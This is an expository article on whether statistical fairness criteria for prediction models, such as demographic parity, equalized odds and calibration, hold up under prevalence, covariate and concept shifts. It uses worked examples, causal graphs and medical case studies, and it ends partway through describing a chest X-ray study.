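# Whether statistical fairness criteria survive changes in the data, and what causal models add

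## Fairness criteria, data shifts and causal models: the basic ideas

A statistical fairness criterion requires that some rate in a prediction model's results be equal across groups of people, such as men and women or patients of different races. The rate might be the share of people the model flags, or the share it flags by mistake. Anyone with the model's outputs, the true outcomes and the group memberships can compute these rates. The rates describe one set of data, but organisations then use the model on other people, in other places and in later years. Research on fairness under distribution shift studies when a model that met a criterion in testing will still meet it in use. Some of this research uses causal models, which are diagrams or equations that describe what causes what in the data.

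Davis, Dorn and colleagues (2025), in *Emerging algorithmic bias*, trained a model on 2013 records from US Department of Veterans Affairs hospitals to predict whether a patient would develop pneumonia within 30 days of surgery. The model did not use race as an input. Among 2013 patients held out of training, it correctly left unflagged 81% of those who did not develop pneumonia, and this rate differed by only 1.2 percentage points between Black and White patients. A hospital that tolerates gaps of two points would have passed the model on this measure. Davis and colleagues then ran the same model on operations from 2014 to 2023. As the data changed, the rate fell for both groups, but faster for Black patients, and the gap widened.

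The same thing can happen when a model is used in a different place. Schrouff, Harris and colleagues (2022), in *Diagnosing failures of fairness transfer across distribution shift in real-world medical settings*, describe the worry that a model may meet fairness criteria in "Hospital A" but fail them in "Hospital B".

### What the criteria measure

The sensitive attribute $A$ is the group membership across which people judge fairness. $X$ stands for the features used for the prediction, $Y$ for the outcome, and $R$ for the model's output. $R$ may be a score, such as a 5% risk, or a yes-or-no decision, usually made by comparing a score with a threshold. In the veterans' example, $A$ is race, $X$ includes earlier illnesses and the type of operation, $Y = 1$ means pneumonia, and $R = 1$ means a predicted risk above 3.7%.

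"Positive" means only that $Y$ or $R$ equals 1. In medicine, 1 usually stands for the bad event, while in lending it often stands for repayment. A "false positive" can therefore be a needless alarm in one paper and a loan to someone who doesn't repay it in another.

The basic rates are these, with the pneumonia model's overall figures for 2013:

| Rate | Definition | Pneumonia model |
| --- | --- | --- |
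| Base rate | $P(Y=1)$ | 2.3% |
| True positive rate (sensitivity) | $P(R=1 \mid Y=1)$ | 72.2% |
| False positive rate (1 minus specificity) | $P(R=1 \mid Y=0)$ | 19.0% |
| Positive predictive value | $P(Y=1 \mid R=1)$ | 8.2% |
| Negative predictive value | $P(Y=0 \mid R=0)$ | 99.2% |

To define these quantities for a single group $a$, we add the condition $A=a$ to each definition, so the group's base rate is $P(Y=1 \mid A=a)$. True and false positive rates are computed among people with the same actual outcome, and predictive values among people with the same model output. This model flags 72% of the patients who develop pneumonia, but more than nine in ten of the patients it flags never develop it, because the disease is rare.

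Researchers have proposed dozens of fairness criteria. The chapter *Classification*, from the textbook *Fairness and Machine Learning* by Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan, reduces them to three families, each defined by a statistical independence condition.

Independence, $R \perp A$, means that the output carries no information about the group. For a yes-or-no decision this is

$$P(R=1 \mid A=a) = P(R=1 \mid A=b)$$

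for all groups $a$ and $b$. The usual names are demographic parity and statistical parity. The criterion protects each group's share of positive decisions, whatever the outcomes in that group. As Mitchell, Potash and colleagues (2018), in *Prediction-Based Decisions and Fairness*, point out, this can be attractive where the recorded outcome is itself suspect, as when arrests stand in for crimes. Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, raise two objections. A decision-maker can satisfy demographic parity by accepting qualified people from one group and unqualified people from another, so long as the percentages match. And if base rates differ, even a perfect predictor violates it.

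Their own proposal belongs to the family called separation, $R \perp A \mid Y$. Among people with the same outcome, the output must not depend on the group. For a yes-or-no decision, this means that $P(R=1 \mid A=a, Y=y)$ has the same value in every group $a$, both for $y=0$ and for $y=1$.

Equalized odds requires equal true positive rates and equal false positive rates across groups, so that people with the same outcome don't face different chances of error because of their group. Hardt and colleagues also define a weaker version, equal opportunity, which requires only equal true positive rates. Clinical papers use different terms for the same conditions. *The ethics of data mining in healthcare*, for example, defines equal opportunity as identical sensitivity across groups, and equalized odds as identical sensitivity and specificity.

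Sufficiency, $Y \perp A \mid R$, swaps the roles of outcome and output:

$$P(Y=1 \mid R=r, A=a) = P(Y=1 \mid R=r, A=b) \quad \text{for every value } r.$$

Under sufficiency, an output has the same meaning in every group, so a doctor can interpret a score without knowing the patient's group. For yes-or-no decisions, sufficiency requires equal positive and negative predictive values across groups. This is commonly called predictive parity, though some authors reserve that name for equal positive predictive values alone. For scores, the criterion is usually stated as calibration by group, $P(Y=1 \mid R=r, A=a) = r$, which means that in every group, 5% of the patients with a score of 5% have the outcome. Calibration by group implies sufficiency, and a score that meets sufficiency can be calibrated by group by relabelling its values. Turning a calibrated score into a decision can break sufficiency,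 because the people above the threshold may have higher scores on average in one group than in another, which makes the predictive values differ.

Mitchell and colleagues link separation to the viewpoint of the people whom the model evaluates, and sufficiency to that of the decision-maker, who knows the output but not yet the outcome. In general one cannot have both. Write $p_a$ for the base rate of group $a$, and suppose all groups share one true positive rate (TPR) and one false positive rate (FPR). Then the positive predictive value (PPV) of group $a$ is

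$$\text{PPV}_a = \frac{\text{TPR} \cdot p_a}{\text{TPR} \cdot p_a + \text{FPR} \cdot (1-p_a)}.$$

With the pneumonia model's error rates, the predictive value is 8.2% for a group with a base rate of 2.3% and 15.5% for a group with twice that base rate. So when base rates differ, a model that produces some false positives cannot satisfy both equalized odds and predictive parity.

The best-known dispute over fairness criteria concerned COMPAS, a tool that rates defendants' risk of reoffending. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica reported that, among defendants who were not rearrested, COMPAS had wrongly rated Black defendants as high risk twice as often as white defendants. The tool's developer, Northpointe, answered that its positive predictive values were about equal for the two groups. Both findings were correct, and no tool could have satisfied both sides, because rearrest rates differed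 between the groups and prediction was imperfect.

Real models meet these criteria only approximately, so analysts measure the gap between two groups' rates and set a tolerance for it.

All three families of criteria depend only on the joint distribution of $A$, $Y$ and $R$. If each variable takes two values, eight probabilities fix that distribution and are enough to check every criterion above. Hardt and colleagues call such criteria "oblivious" because checking them requires neither the features nor the model's formula. *Classification* uses the word "observational" and extends it to conditions that also involve $X$. Such criteria are also called "statistical". They let an outsider audit a secret model, but such an audit cannot reveal how a disparity arose.

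### How data can shift

A distribution shift is any difference between the source, the data on which people built and tested a model, and the target, the data on which they use it. To say what has changed, it helps to split the joint distribution of group, features and outcome into factors. The rules of probability allow two useful ways of doing so:

$$P(A, X, Y) = P(A)\,P(Y \mid A)\,P(X \mid Y, A)$$

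$$P(A, X, Y) = P(A)\,P(X \mid A)\,P(Y \mid X, A)$$

We call these the outcome-first and features-first factorisations. Both hold for every distribution. Each simple kind of shift changes one factor in one of these factorisations and leaves the other factors in that factorisation unchanged.

| Shift | Factor that moves | Example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Demographic | $P(A)$, in either factorisation | A larger share of patients are women |
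| Prevalence | $P(Y \mid A)$, outcome-first | A disease is more common in another region |
| Acquisition | $P(X \mid Y, A)$, outcome-first | A new camera photographs the same skin conditions |
| Covariate | $P(X \mid A)$, features-first | An economic downturn lowers loan applicants' incomes |
| Concept | $P(Y \mid X, A)$, features-first | A new drug changes how patients with the same records fare |

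The same shift can change one factor in one factorisation and two in another. Suppose 10% of a group have a disease, and a blood marker appears in 80% of the ill and 20% of the healthy. Then 26% of the group carry the marker, and 31% of carriers are ill. Now suppose the disease becomes twice as common, while the marker stays just as common among the ill and among the healthy. This prevalence shift changes only one factor in the outcome-first factorisation but both factors in the features-first factorisation, since 32% of the group now carry the marker and half of carriers are ill.

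A covariate shift can also raise the base rate. If the share of people with the marker in the original group rises from 26% to 50%, while the risk with the marker and the risk without it stay the same, the base rate rises from 10% to about 17%. A hospital that knows only that illness has become more common therefore cannot tell which shift has occurred.

A shift is compound when more than one factor changes in each factorisation. Barrainkua, Gordaliza and colleagues (2022), in *A Survey on Preserving Fairness Guarantees in Changing Environments*, judge that most real shifts are compound, and the veterans' data support this. Women's share of operations rose from 7.6% in 2013 to 11.5% in 2023, while the rate of readmission to hospital fell from 9.3% to 7.3%. Even if no women had been readmitted, the rise in their share would account for less than half a percentage point of that fall. Schrouff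 and colleagues give the example of a new medical device that produces different images and also reaches different patients.

The names in the table are not universal, and the meaning of "covariate shift" varies the most. *Supervised Algorithmic Fairness in Distribution Shifts* (2024) defines it as any change in the distribution of $X$. *Fair When Trained, Unfair When Deployed* (2022) also requires the distribution of the outcome given the features to stay the same, and leaves the group out of the definition. *Fairness under Covariate Shift* (2023) holds $P(Y \mid X, A)$ fixed, as the table does, but also lets group sizes change. It describes an "asymmetric" case in which only one group's features shift, which can happen when the source data cover that group poorly. Schrouff and colleagues use the term for a change in the distribution of the features given their direct causes. When a disease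 causes the appearance of an image, this is the table's acquisition shift.

"Label shift" is almost as ambiguous. Barrainkua and colleagues use it for prevalence shift, while Schrouff and colleagues include changes in how clinicians assign the labels. "Demographic shift" also has two senses. In the loose sense, $P(A)$ changes and other things may change too. In the strict sense, $P(A)$ changes but the joint distribution of features and outcomes within each group stays the same. *Improving Fair Training under Correlation Shifts* (2023) attributes the strict sense to Giguere and colleagues, and the table follows it. A guarantee proved for one meaning of a term may not hold for another.

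### Causal graphs

Since both factorisations hold for any data, neither contains information about how the data came about. A causal graph adds that information, in the form of assumptions. Singh, Singh and colleagues (2019), in *Fairness Violations and Mitigation under Covariate Shift*, use a small one about diagnosing flu. Let $Y$ be whether a person has flu and $A$ whether the person is a child or an adult. There are two features, exposure to the virus ($E$) and measured body temperature ($T$). The arrows are

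$$A \to Y, \quad E \to Y, \quad Y \to T, \quad A \to T.$$

An arrow $E \to Y$ means exposure is a direct cause of flu. A variable's mechanism is the rule by which its direct causes produce it. Temperature here depends on flu and age, so its mechanism appears in the data as $P(T \mid Y, A)$. Multiplying the mechanisms gives a third factorisation, $P(A)\,P(E)\,P(Y \mid A, E)\,P(T \mid Y, A)$, and this one is a claim about the world that could be false.

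To represent two hospitals in one graph, researchers add an environment variable $S$, with $S=0$ for the source and $S=1$ for the target. An arrow from $S$ to a variable marks a mechanism that may differ between them. Singh and colleagues draw two:

$$S \to A, \quad S \to T.$$

The mix of ages differs between sites, and so does the quality of temperature readings, because clinicians take them at one site and patients take their own at the other. The missing arrow $S \to Y$ is just as important, because leaving it out means assuming that people of the same age group and exposure are equally likely to have flu at both sites. A vaccination campaign at one site would make that assumption false. The notation rests on a principle that Singh and colleagues call the invariance of mechanisms, which says that a change in one mechanism leaves the others unchanged.

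The graph also shows which variables must be independent of each other, through a procedure called d-separation. The procedure considers every path between two variables, whichever way the arrows point. A chain ($S \to A \to Y$) or a fork ($T \leftarrow A \to Y$) transmits dependence until one conditions on the middle variable, that is, compares only people with the same value of it. A collision ($S \to T \leftarrow Y$) blocks the path until one conditions on the middle variable or on something it causes. If every path is blocked, the two variables are independent given whatever one has conditioned on.

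In the flu example, if we condition on age group $A$ but not temperature $T$, every path from site $S$ to flu $Y$ is blocked, either at $A$ or at the collision in $T$. This gives $Y \perp S \mid A$, so $P(Y \mid A)$ is the same at both sites. Conditioning on temperature as well opens the path $S \to T \leftarrow Y$. A reading of 38 degrees from a careless home measurement is weaker evidence of flu than the same reading from a clinician, so the chance of flu given age and temperature can differ by site.

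A fairness criterion transfers when a model that meets it in the source also meets it in the target. The criteria are independence statements, so the same procedure applies to them once $R$ is in the graph. The same arrow from $S$ affects different criteria in different ways.

### Interventions and potential outcomes

An intervention sets a variable directly, replacing the mechanism that normally determines it. Suppose a nurse gives feverish patients a drug that brings their temperature down to 37 degrees. In the graph, this deletes the arrows into $T$. The drug does not affect whether they have flu, since no arrow runs from $T$ to $Y$. But observing a temperature of 37 degrees in an untreated person is evidence against flu. The usual notation is $P(Y \mid do(T=37))$ for the intervention and $P(Y \mid T=37)$ for the observation.

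Hospitals predict outcomes so that they can intervene, and the intervention can change the recorded outcome $Y$. Let $D=1$ mean that a surgical patient gets extra preventive care and $D=0$ that the patient gets the usual care. Each patient has two potential outcomes, $Y(1)$ with the extra care and $Y(0)$ without it. The records contain only the outcome under the care the patient got. If the model flags a patient who then gets extra care and stays well, the patient is recorded as $Y=0$ and looks like a false alarm, even if $Y(0)$ was 1.

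Counterfactual equalized odds responds to this by replacing the recorded outcome with the potential outcome under a fixed baseline decision, here the usual care:

$$P(R=1 \mid Y(0)=y, A=a) = P(R=1 \mid Y(0)=y, A=b) \quad \text{for } y = 0 \text{ and } y = 1.$$

Counterfactual fairness has a confusingly similar name and concerns a different hypothetical. Mitchell and colleagues separate the two by what one imagines changing: the decision, or the sensitive attribute itself. Write $R(b)$ for the output that a person would have received had their sensitive attribute been $b$. Counterfactual fairness then requires, for people with features $x$ in group $a$,

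$$P(R(a)=r \mid X=x, A=a) = P(R(b)=r \mid X=x, A=a) \quad \text{for every } r \text{ and } b.$$

Computing a counterfactual takes more than editing one field in a person's record. In the flu graph, age affects temperature, so finding what the model would have output if a child had been an adult also requires finding what the child's temperature would have been.

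## Which criteria survive which kind of shift

In this example, two groups, $a$ and $b$, have 1,000 people each. A single feature $X$ equals 1 for half of each group. In both groups, 80% of the people with $X=1$ have the outcome, and 20% of those with $X=0$ do. The model flags everyone with $X=1$ and nobody else, so $R=X$. In each group, 400 of the 500 people it flags have the outcome, as do 100 of the 500 it doesn't flag. The base rate is therefore 0.5, the true positive rate is 0.8, the false positive rate is 0.2, and both predictive values are 0.8.

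Because the groups are alike, the model meets demographic parity, equalized odds and predictive parity at the same time. This depends on the equal base rates. *Classification* proves that when base rates differ, no two of the three criteria can hold together, provided that the outcome is yes-or-no and the model is informative but makes errors of both kinds. So if the base rate changes in group $b$ alone, at least two of the three must fail. Which one can survive depends on how the base rate changed.

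Suppose the share of group $b$ with the outcome falls from 0.5 to 0.32. One possible cause is a covariate shift, in which $X=1$ becomes less common in $b$, falling from half the group to 20%, while the risk at each value of $X$ stays the same. Out of 1,000 people in $b$, the model then flags 200, of whom 160 have the outcome, and misses another 160 among the remaining 800. It catches only half of the people with the outcome and flags just 40 of the 680 without it, but the risk among flagged people is still 80%.

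The same fall could come from a prevalence shift, in which the outcome becomes rarer in $b$ but $X=1$ stays as common as before among people with the outcome and among people without it. The model then flags 256 of the 320 people with the outcome and 136 of the 680 without it. Its error rates are unchanged, but only 65% of the people it flags now have the outcome.

| Group $b$ | Base rate | Share flagged | True positive rate | False positive rate | Positive predictive value | Negative predictive value |
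| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Before | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| After covariate shift | 0.32 | 0.20 | 0.5 | 0.059 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| After prevalence shift | 0.32 | 0.392 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.653 | 0.895 |

Group $a$ keeps the values in the top row, so the covariate shift breaks equalized odds but not predictive parity, and the prevalence shift does the opposite. Demographic parity fails under both, since the model flags 50% of group $a$ but only 20% of group $b$ after the covariate shift and 39% after the prevalence shift. Someone who knows only that the base rate fell to 0.32 can't tell whether equalized odds or predictive parity has failed.

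### How the criteria depend on base rates

The people whom a model flags in group $a$ are either true positives, who make up a share $p_a\,\text{TPR}_a$ of the group, or false positives, who make up $(1-p_a)\,\text{FPR}_a$. Adding these shares gives the acceptance rate (AR), which is the share of the group with $R=1$:

$$\text{AR}_a = p_a\,\text{TPR}_a + (1-p_a)\,\text{FPR}_a.$$

Dividing the share of true positives by the share of false positives gives the odds that a flagged person has the outcome:

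$$\frac{\text{PPV}_a}{1-\text{PPV}_a} = \frac{p_a}{1-p_a} \times \frac{\text{TPR}_a}{\text{FPR}_a}.$$

Odds are a probability divided by one minus that probability, so a probability of 0.8 corresponds to odds of 4. Statisticians call $\text{TPR}/\text{FPR}$ the likelihood ratio of a positive result. In the prevalence shift above, the base-rate odds of group $b$ fall from 1 to 0.32/0.68, or 0.47. The likelihood ratio is 4, so the odds for a flagged person fall to $4 \times 0.47 = 1.88$, a probability of 0.653.

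The formulas also give the size of the violation to expect. The acceptance rate changes with the base rate at a slope of $\text{TPR}-\text{FPR}$, which is 0.53 for the veterans' pneumonia model. If one group's base rate rose from 2.3% to 4.6% and the error rates stayed the same, the share flagged in that group would rise only from 20.2% to 21.4%, but the positive predictive value would nearly double. So when an outcome is rare, a prevalence shift may have little effect on demographic parity but a large effect on predictive parity.

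### Prevalence shift

Asiaee and Aryan (2026), in *Fairness Under Group-Conditional Prior Probability Shift*, prove that equalized odds always survives a prevalence shift. The proof is short. A fixed model's output depends only on a person's features and group, so

$$P(R=1 \mid Y=y, A=a) = \sum_x P(R=1 \mid X=x, A=a)\,P(X=x \mid Y=y, A=a).$$

The first factor in each term depends only on the model, and the second stays constant by the definition of a prevalence shift. Every group therefore keeps its true and false positive rates even if its base rate changes. Any gap in these rates between groups also stays the same size, so a model with a two-point gap in the source has a two-point gap in the target. Chen, Raab and colleagues (2022) had already stated this invariance in a sentence of *Fairness Transferability Subject to Bounded Distribution Shift*, and Asiaee and Aryan extend it to whole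 score distributions.

The result also provides a test of whether only prevalence has changed. A pure prevalence shift within each racial group could not have widened the error-rate gap in the veterans' data, so something else must have changed as well.

For demographic parity, Asiaee and Aryan prove an impossibility theorem. Suppose a model has equal acceptance rates in both groups before the shift and again after it, and write $p_a'$ and $p_b'$ for the new base rates. Subtracting the old acceptance rates from the new ones gives

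$$(p_a'-p_a)(\text{TPR}_a-\text{FPR}_a) = (p_b'-p_b)(\text{TPR}_b-\text{FPR}_b).$$

Demographic parity can hold both before and after the shift only if the base rates move in exactly this proportion. If only one group's base rate moves, the equation requires that group's true and false positive rates to be equal, which would make the model useless for that group. In the example, the base rate of $a$ does not move, so the left side is 0, while the right side is $-0.18 \times 0.6 = -0.108$, which accounts for the gap between 0.392 and 0.5. If both groups have the same error rates, parity survives only when their base rates change by the same number of percentage points.

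Asiaee and Aryan also say that demographic parity survives if every group's base rate changes by the same ratio. This is true only if the groups share a false positive rate. Suppose group $a$ has a base rate of 0.5, a true positive rate of 0.8 and a false positive rate of 0.2, while group $b$ has a base rate of 0.25, a true positive rate of 0.8 and a false positive rate of 0.4. The model flags half of each group. If both base rates halve, it flags 35% of $a$ and 45% of $b$. The equation gives the correct condition. For example, if the base rate of $a$ fell from 0.5 to 0.4, that of $b$ would have to fall from 0.25 to 0.10 to preserve parity, and the model would then flag 44% of each group.

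Predictive parity, meaning equal positive predictive values in two groups, survives a prevalence shift only if the base-rate odds change by the same factor in both groups. The shift leaves likelihood ratios fixed, so the odds that a flagged person is a true positive change by the same factor as the base-rate odds in their group. The same condition applies to negative predictive values.

Changing both base rates by the same ratio doesn't keep the positive predictive values equal. Let group $a$ again have a base rate of 0.5 and a likelihood ratio of 4, and let group $b$ have a base rate of 0.2 and a likelihood ratio of 16. Both positive predictive values are 0.8. If the base rate of $a$ falls to 0.32, its odds fall to 47% of what they were. For the predictive values to stay equal, the odds of $b$ must fall by the same proportion, which puts its base rate at 0.105. Cutting both base rates by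 the same ratio would put it at 0.128.

Asiaee and Aryan's theorem on predictive parity is looser. Under this theorem, a model that meets predictive parity under two sets of base rates must either have equal likelihood ratios in the two groups or face shifts that satisfy a nonlinear constraint. Equal likelihood ratios aren't enough to protect the criterion, though. In the opening example, both groups have a likelihood ratio of 4 before and after the prevalence shift, but their predictive values still diverge. When likelihood ratios are equal, predictive parity holds only if the base rates are equal too. The constraint that matters is that the odds change by the same factor in both groups.

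Calibration by group is even more fragile, because it requires each score to equal the actual risk in every group. Suppose a model gives a score of 0.8 to people with $X=1$, and the base rate falls from 0.5 to 0.32 in both groups. The risk for people with that score is now 0.653 in both groups. Sufficiency still holds because the same score corresponds to the same risk in each group, but calibration fails because the scores now overstate everyone's risk. Calibration survives a prevalence shift only in groups whose base rate does not change.

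Asiaee and Aryan checked their results on simulated data for two groups with source base rates of 0.3 and 0.5, varying the target base rates between 0.1 and 0.7 in opposite directions. The equalized-odds gap, the sum of the gaps in true and false positive rates, stayed at about 0.03. The gap in acceptance rates was near zero when base rates matched and rose above 0.2 at the largest shift. They repeated the test on census income records, resampling men and women to set the base rates. An unadjusted model had an acceptance gap of 0.149 when the base rates were 0.20 and 0.25, and of 0.216 when they were 0.08 and 0.45. Because they constructed these shifts to keep $P(X \mid Y, A)$ fixed, the experiments confirm the algebra but don't show how often real shifts keep that distribution fixed.

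The same distinction matters for a popular way of making neural networks fairer, which is to remove information about group membership from the internal representation the network computes from its input. *Is invariance all you need for algorithmic fairness?* (Parikh, Petersen and colleagues, 2026) compares two versions. A developer can make the representation's distribution the same across groups overall, which guarantees demographic parity, or only among people with the same outcome, which guarantees equalized odds. Alignment within outcomes survives a prevalence shift, but overall alignment generally does not, because a change in base rates changes the mix of positive and negative cases in each group.

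Parikh and colleagues suggest several causes of prevalence shifts, including a new contraceptive pill that affects women's risk of a disease but not men's. Another cause is resampling, in which developers add or remove positive cases, often to balance a dataset. Error rates measured on the balanced data carry over to the population, but acceptance rates and predictive values need correcting for the true base rates.

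The example of new diagnostic criteria that fit one group better is less clearly a change in the base rate alone. If the new criteria bring in milder cases, people with the diagnosis will have different features on average than before. $P(X \mid Y, A)$ then changes along with the base rate, and the guarantee for equalized odds no longer applies. The same happens whenever a disease becomes more common mainly in its mild form.

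### Covariate shift

Under covariate shift, error rates can change even though the model classifies each person as before. Suppose 1,500 people with $X=0$ join the original 1,000 in group $b$. The share with $X=1$ falls from 50% to 20%, as in the example, but the model still flags the same 500 people. The number of people without the outcome rises from 500 to 1,700, so the same 100 false positives now give a false positive rate of 5.9% instead of 20%. The newcomers also include 300 people with the outcome, all of whom the model misses, so the true positive rate drops from 80% to 50%.

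Corbett-Davies and Goel (2018), in *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness*, use a similar case to argue that false positive rates are a poor measure of how well a group fares. They imagine that prosecutors start enforcing low-level drug laws, mainly against Black people. The new defendants have a low risk of violent crime, so courts release them before trial. The false positive rate for Black defendants falls because the group now includes more people who are released and would not reoffend. Yet the new policy has arguably harmed Black people. A covariate shift can therefore close an error-rate gap without any improvement in how the group is treated.

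Corbett-Davies and Goel explain the general pattern through the distribution of true risk, $P(Y=1 \mid X, A)$, within a group. If a model flags everyone whose true risk is above a threshold, this distribution determines all of the group's rates. For example, the acceptance rate is the share of the group above the threshold, and the positive predictive value is the average risk among those people. A covariate shift changes how common each feature value is, so it can change the risk distribution and, with it, all of these rates.

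Medical researchers call the effect on error rates the spectrum effect. *The spectrum effect in tests for risk prediction, screening, and diagnosis* models a test that flags patients whose measurement exceeds a fixed threshold. When the population's average measurement falls, the disease becomes rarer, sensitivity falls and specificity rises, with both varying by around 30%. A hospital test for patients with a suspected disease will therefore usually miss a larger share of cases when family doctors use it for screening. *Foundational Statistical Principles in Medical Research* gives the more familiar advice to treat sensitivity and specificity as stable and expect predictive values to change with prevalence, though it notes that sensitivity and specificity can vary in practice. This advice is right for a prevalence shift but can be backwards for a covariate shift.

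Stronger covariate shifts tend to do more damage. In the experiments of *Robust Fairness under Covariate Shift* (2020), violations of equalized odds grew overall as the shift became more intense. For demographic parity, Chen and colleagues derive a limit on the damage. For each group $g$, let $w_g(x)$ be the share of people with features $x$ in the target divided by their share in the source. The acceptance gap between two groups can grow by at most

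$$\sum_g \sqrt{\text{AR}_g\,(1-\text{AR}_g)\,\text{Var}(w_g)},$$

where both the acceptance rates and the variance come from the source. In the example, $w_b$ is 0.4 for $X=1$ and 1.6 for $X=0$, which gives a variance of 0.36. The limit is therefore $\sqrt{0.25 \times 0.36} = 0.3$, exactly the gap that opens between 0.5 and 0.2. The formula also shows that acceptance rates near one half are the most exposed. It is useful before deployment, when nobody has target data but someone can say how large a shift is plausible. Once target features are available, it is simpler to run the model on them and count.

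Calibration by group survives covariate shift if the score equals the true risk given all the features and the group. *Classification* shows that such a score is calibrated in every subset of people that the features define. A covariate shift changes only how many people have each combination of features, so 80% of people with a score of 0.8 still have the outcome.

Coarser scores lack this protection. *Bridging Multicalibration and Out-of-distribution Generalization Beyond Covariate Shift* (Wu, Cui and colleagues, 2024) points out that a model can be calibrated by giving everyone the average risk. In the example, a score of 0.5 for everyone is calibrated in both groups before the covariate shift, but it is wrong for group $b$ afterward, when the base rate there falls to 0.32. Real scores are less coarse than this but coarser than the true risk, because they leave out some features or combine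 people whose risks differ.

Yes-or-no decisions can also group together people with different risks. Suppose a feature has three levels with risks of 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9, and the model flags the upper two. If the flagged people in both groups divide evenly between those levels, the positive predictive value is 0.7 in each group. If a covariate shift then leaves three quarters of the flagged people in group $b$ at the middle level, that group's positive predictive value drops to 0.6, even though the three-level score is still calibrated. Predictive parity survived in the opening example only because risk did not vary among the flagged people or among the unflagged people.

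A score can stay calibrated after a shift without equalling the true risk, but only if its errors among people with the same score average to zero when each person is weighted by $w_g(x)$, which depends on the shift. Wu and colleagues describe this through multicalibration, which requires a score to be calibrated across a family of subgroups or weightings. If the family includes the weights that turn the source population into the target population, the score stays calibrated in the target.

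Ye and Li (2026), in *Multicalibration Boosting*, bound the error that can remain in the target population. Suppose the average error in the source, weighted by $h$, is below a tolerance $\alpha$ for every weighting $h$ in the family. If the target is the source reweighted by $h$, its average error is below $\alpha$ divided by the source average of $h$. This limit is looser when the target resembles a small part of the source. If the target consists entirely of a subgroup that made up 5% of the source, the limit is 20 times the tolerance, so a tolerance of 0.01 allows an average error of up to 0.2.

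### Concept shift, demographic shift and mixtures

A concept shift can produce the same fall in the base rate. Suppose a new treatment cuts the risk of everyone in group $b$ by 36%, while their features stay the same. The risk falls from 0.8 to 0.512 for people with $X=1$ and from 0.2 to 0.128 for people with $X=0$, so the base rate is again 0.32. The model still flags half of the group, so this time demographic parity survives. The positive predictive value falls to 0.512 and the false positive rate rises to 0.36. The true positive rate stays at 0.8 because the treatment reduced all risks in the same proportion, but in general it could change too.

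Demographic parity survives every pure concept shift, because a fixed model computes its output from features whose distribution has not changed. Acceptance rates therefore will not reveal whether the model's scores have become badly wrong for one group, which could happen if staff start acting on its predictions.

A demographic shift in the strict sense, where only group sizes change, affects none of the three criteria, because each compares rates within groups and those rates stay the same. Asiaee and Aryan's results also hold when group sizes change alongside base rates. An acquisition shift can change each group's true and false positive rates, so all three criteria can fail.

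Using these rules requires knowing which shift has happened. Chen and colleagues tried to find out with about 1.6 million US census survey records from 2014 to 2018, where the outcome was an income above $50,000. They used a statistical test to score how much each variable had shifted, given the others. Between states, the scores for race, sex, working hours and type of employer were at least 200 times the score for income. Within states over time, income scored 0.1 and every feature scored below 0.01. They conclude that differences between states resemble covariate shift and changes over time resemble prevalence shift.

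If so, equalized odds should hold up better over time, and calibration should hold up better between states. But the conclusion about time is open to doubt because wages tend to rise, so more people in the same jobs with the same hours will cross a fixed line of $50,000. That would be a concept shift, under which equalized odds isn't guaranteed to hold. A test for changes in income given the features can't distinguish this from a prevalence shift, because both change $P(Y \mid X, A)$.

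The effects of compound shifts are harder to predict. Chen and colleagues warn that one cannot combine their limits for covariate and prevalence shift without knowing the distribution in between. The table below therefore covers one shift at a time. It assumes a fixed model whose output depends only on features and group.

| Shift | Demographic parity | Equalized odds | Predictive parity and calibration by group |
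| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Demographic | Survives | Survives | Both survive |
| Prevalence | Survives only if the change in base rate times (TPR − FPR) is the same in every group | Survives | Predictive parity survives only if base-rate odds change by the same factor in every group; calibration fails in any group whose base rate changes |
| Covariate | Can fail | Can fail | Calibration survives if the score equals $P(Y=1 \mid X, A)$; it can fail for coarser scores, as can predictive parity for decisions |
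| Concept | Survives | Can fail | Both can fail |

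## Experiments on whether fairness carries over to new data

### Moving a model to another place

Schrouff and colleagues trained a model to diagnose skin conditions from photographs, age and sex, using 12,024 cases from a remote dermatology service with 17 sites in two US states. The model ranks 26 conditions and an "other" category, and an answer counted as correct if the right condition was among its top three. On 1,924 US cases held out of training, accuracy was between 87.8% and 88.9% in every adult age group, with a largest gap of 1.05 percentage points. On 1,843 cases from Colombia, accuracy was 82% for adults under 30 but 69% for patients aged 65 and over, and the largest gap was 12.86 points.

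The oldest group in Colombia had only 226 patients, so the margin of error on that gap is about seven points either way. Even so, chance is unlikely to explain the change. The gap changed in the same direction in a larger second target, 21,661 cases from skin cancer clinics in Australia and New Zealand, where it was 21 points between the same two age groups.

The accuracy gap between age groups also grew within a single condition, so harder-to-recognise conditions among older patients at the new site can't fully explain the wider gap in overall accuracy. For seborrhoeic keratosis, a common harmless growth, the gap was 4 points in the US data and 32 points in the Australian data, although few of the US test patients had this condition.

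Fairness between the sexes carried over much better. The accuracy gap was 1.2 points in the US, 0.8 in Colombia and 2.3 in Australia. The largest gap between skin types also stayed about the same, at 6 points in the US and 5.5 in Colombia, but the group with the darkest skin had only 53 US patients.

In a second experiment, Schrouff and colleagues used the first 24 hours of hospital records to predict whether a patient would stay in intensive care for more than three days. The source data covered 17,641 patients in the general intensive-care units of a Boston hospital, and the target data covered 10,442 in its cardiac units. The accuracy gap between the sexes rose from about 1 point to 2.7, and the gap in acceptance rates rose from 0.002 to 0.016. Violations of equalized odds did not change significantly for either sex or age.

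The rise in the sex gap is weak evidence of a real change. The reported error margins come from training the model ten times, but all ten versions were tested on the same patients. The source test set had only about 1,760 patients, half of them women, and a sample of that size gives the gap a margin of error of nearly four points either way.

The largest accuracy gap between age groups stayed at about 7 points, but that figure alone doesn't show that the groups' relative accuracy changed. The model was less accurate for patients aged 45 to 64 than for younger adults in the general units, but about equally accurate for both in the cardiac units.

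Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization*, trained 3,456 models on chest X-rays from a Boston hospital, varying the condition to be detected, the sensitive attribute, the training method and its settings. They then tested the models on five other datasets from the US, Spain and Vietnam. They measured unfairness as the gap between two groups in how often the model missed an illness.

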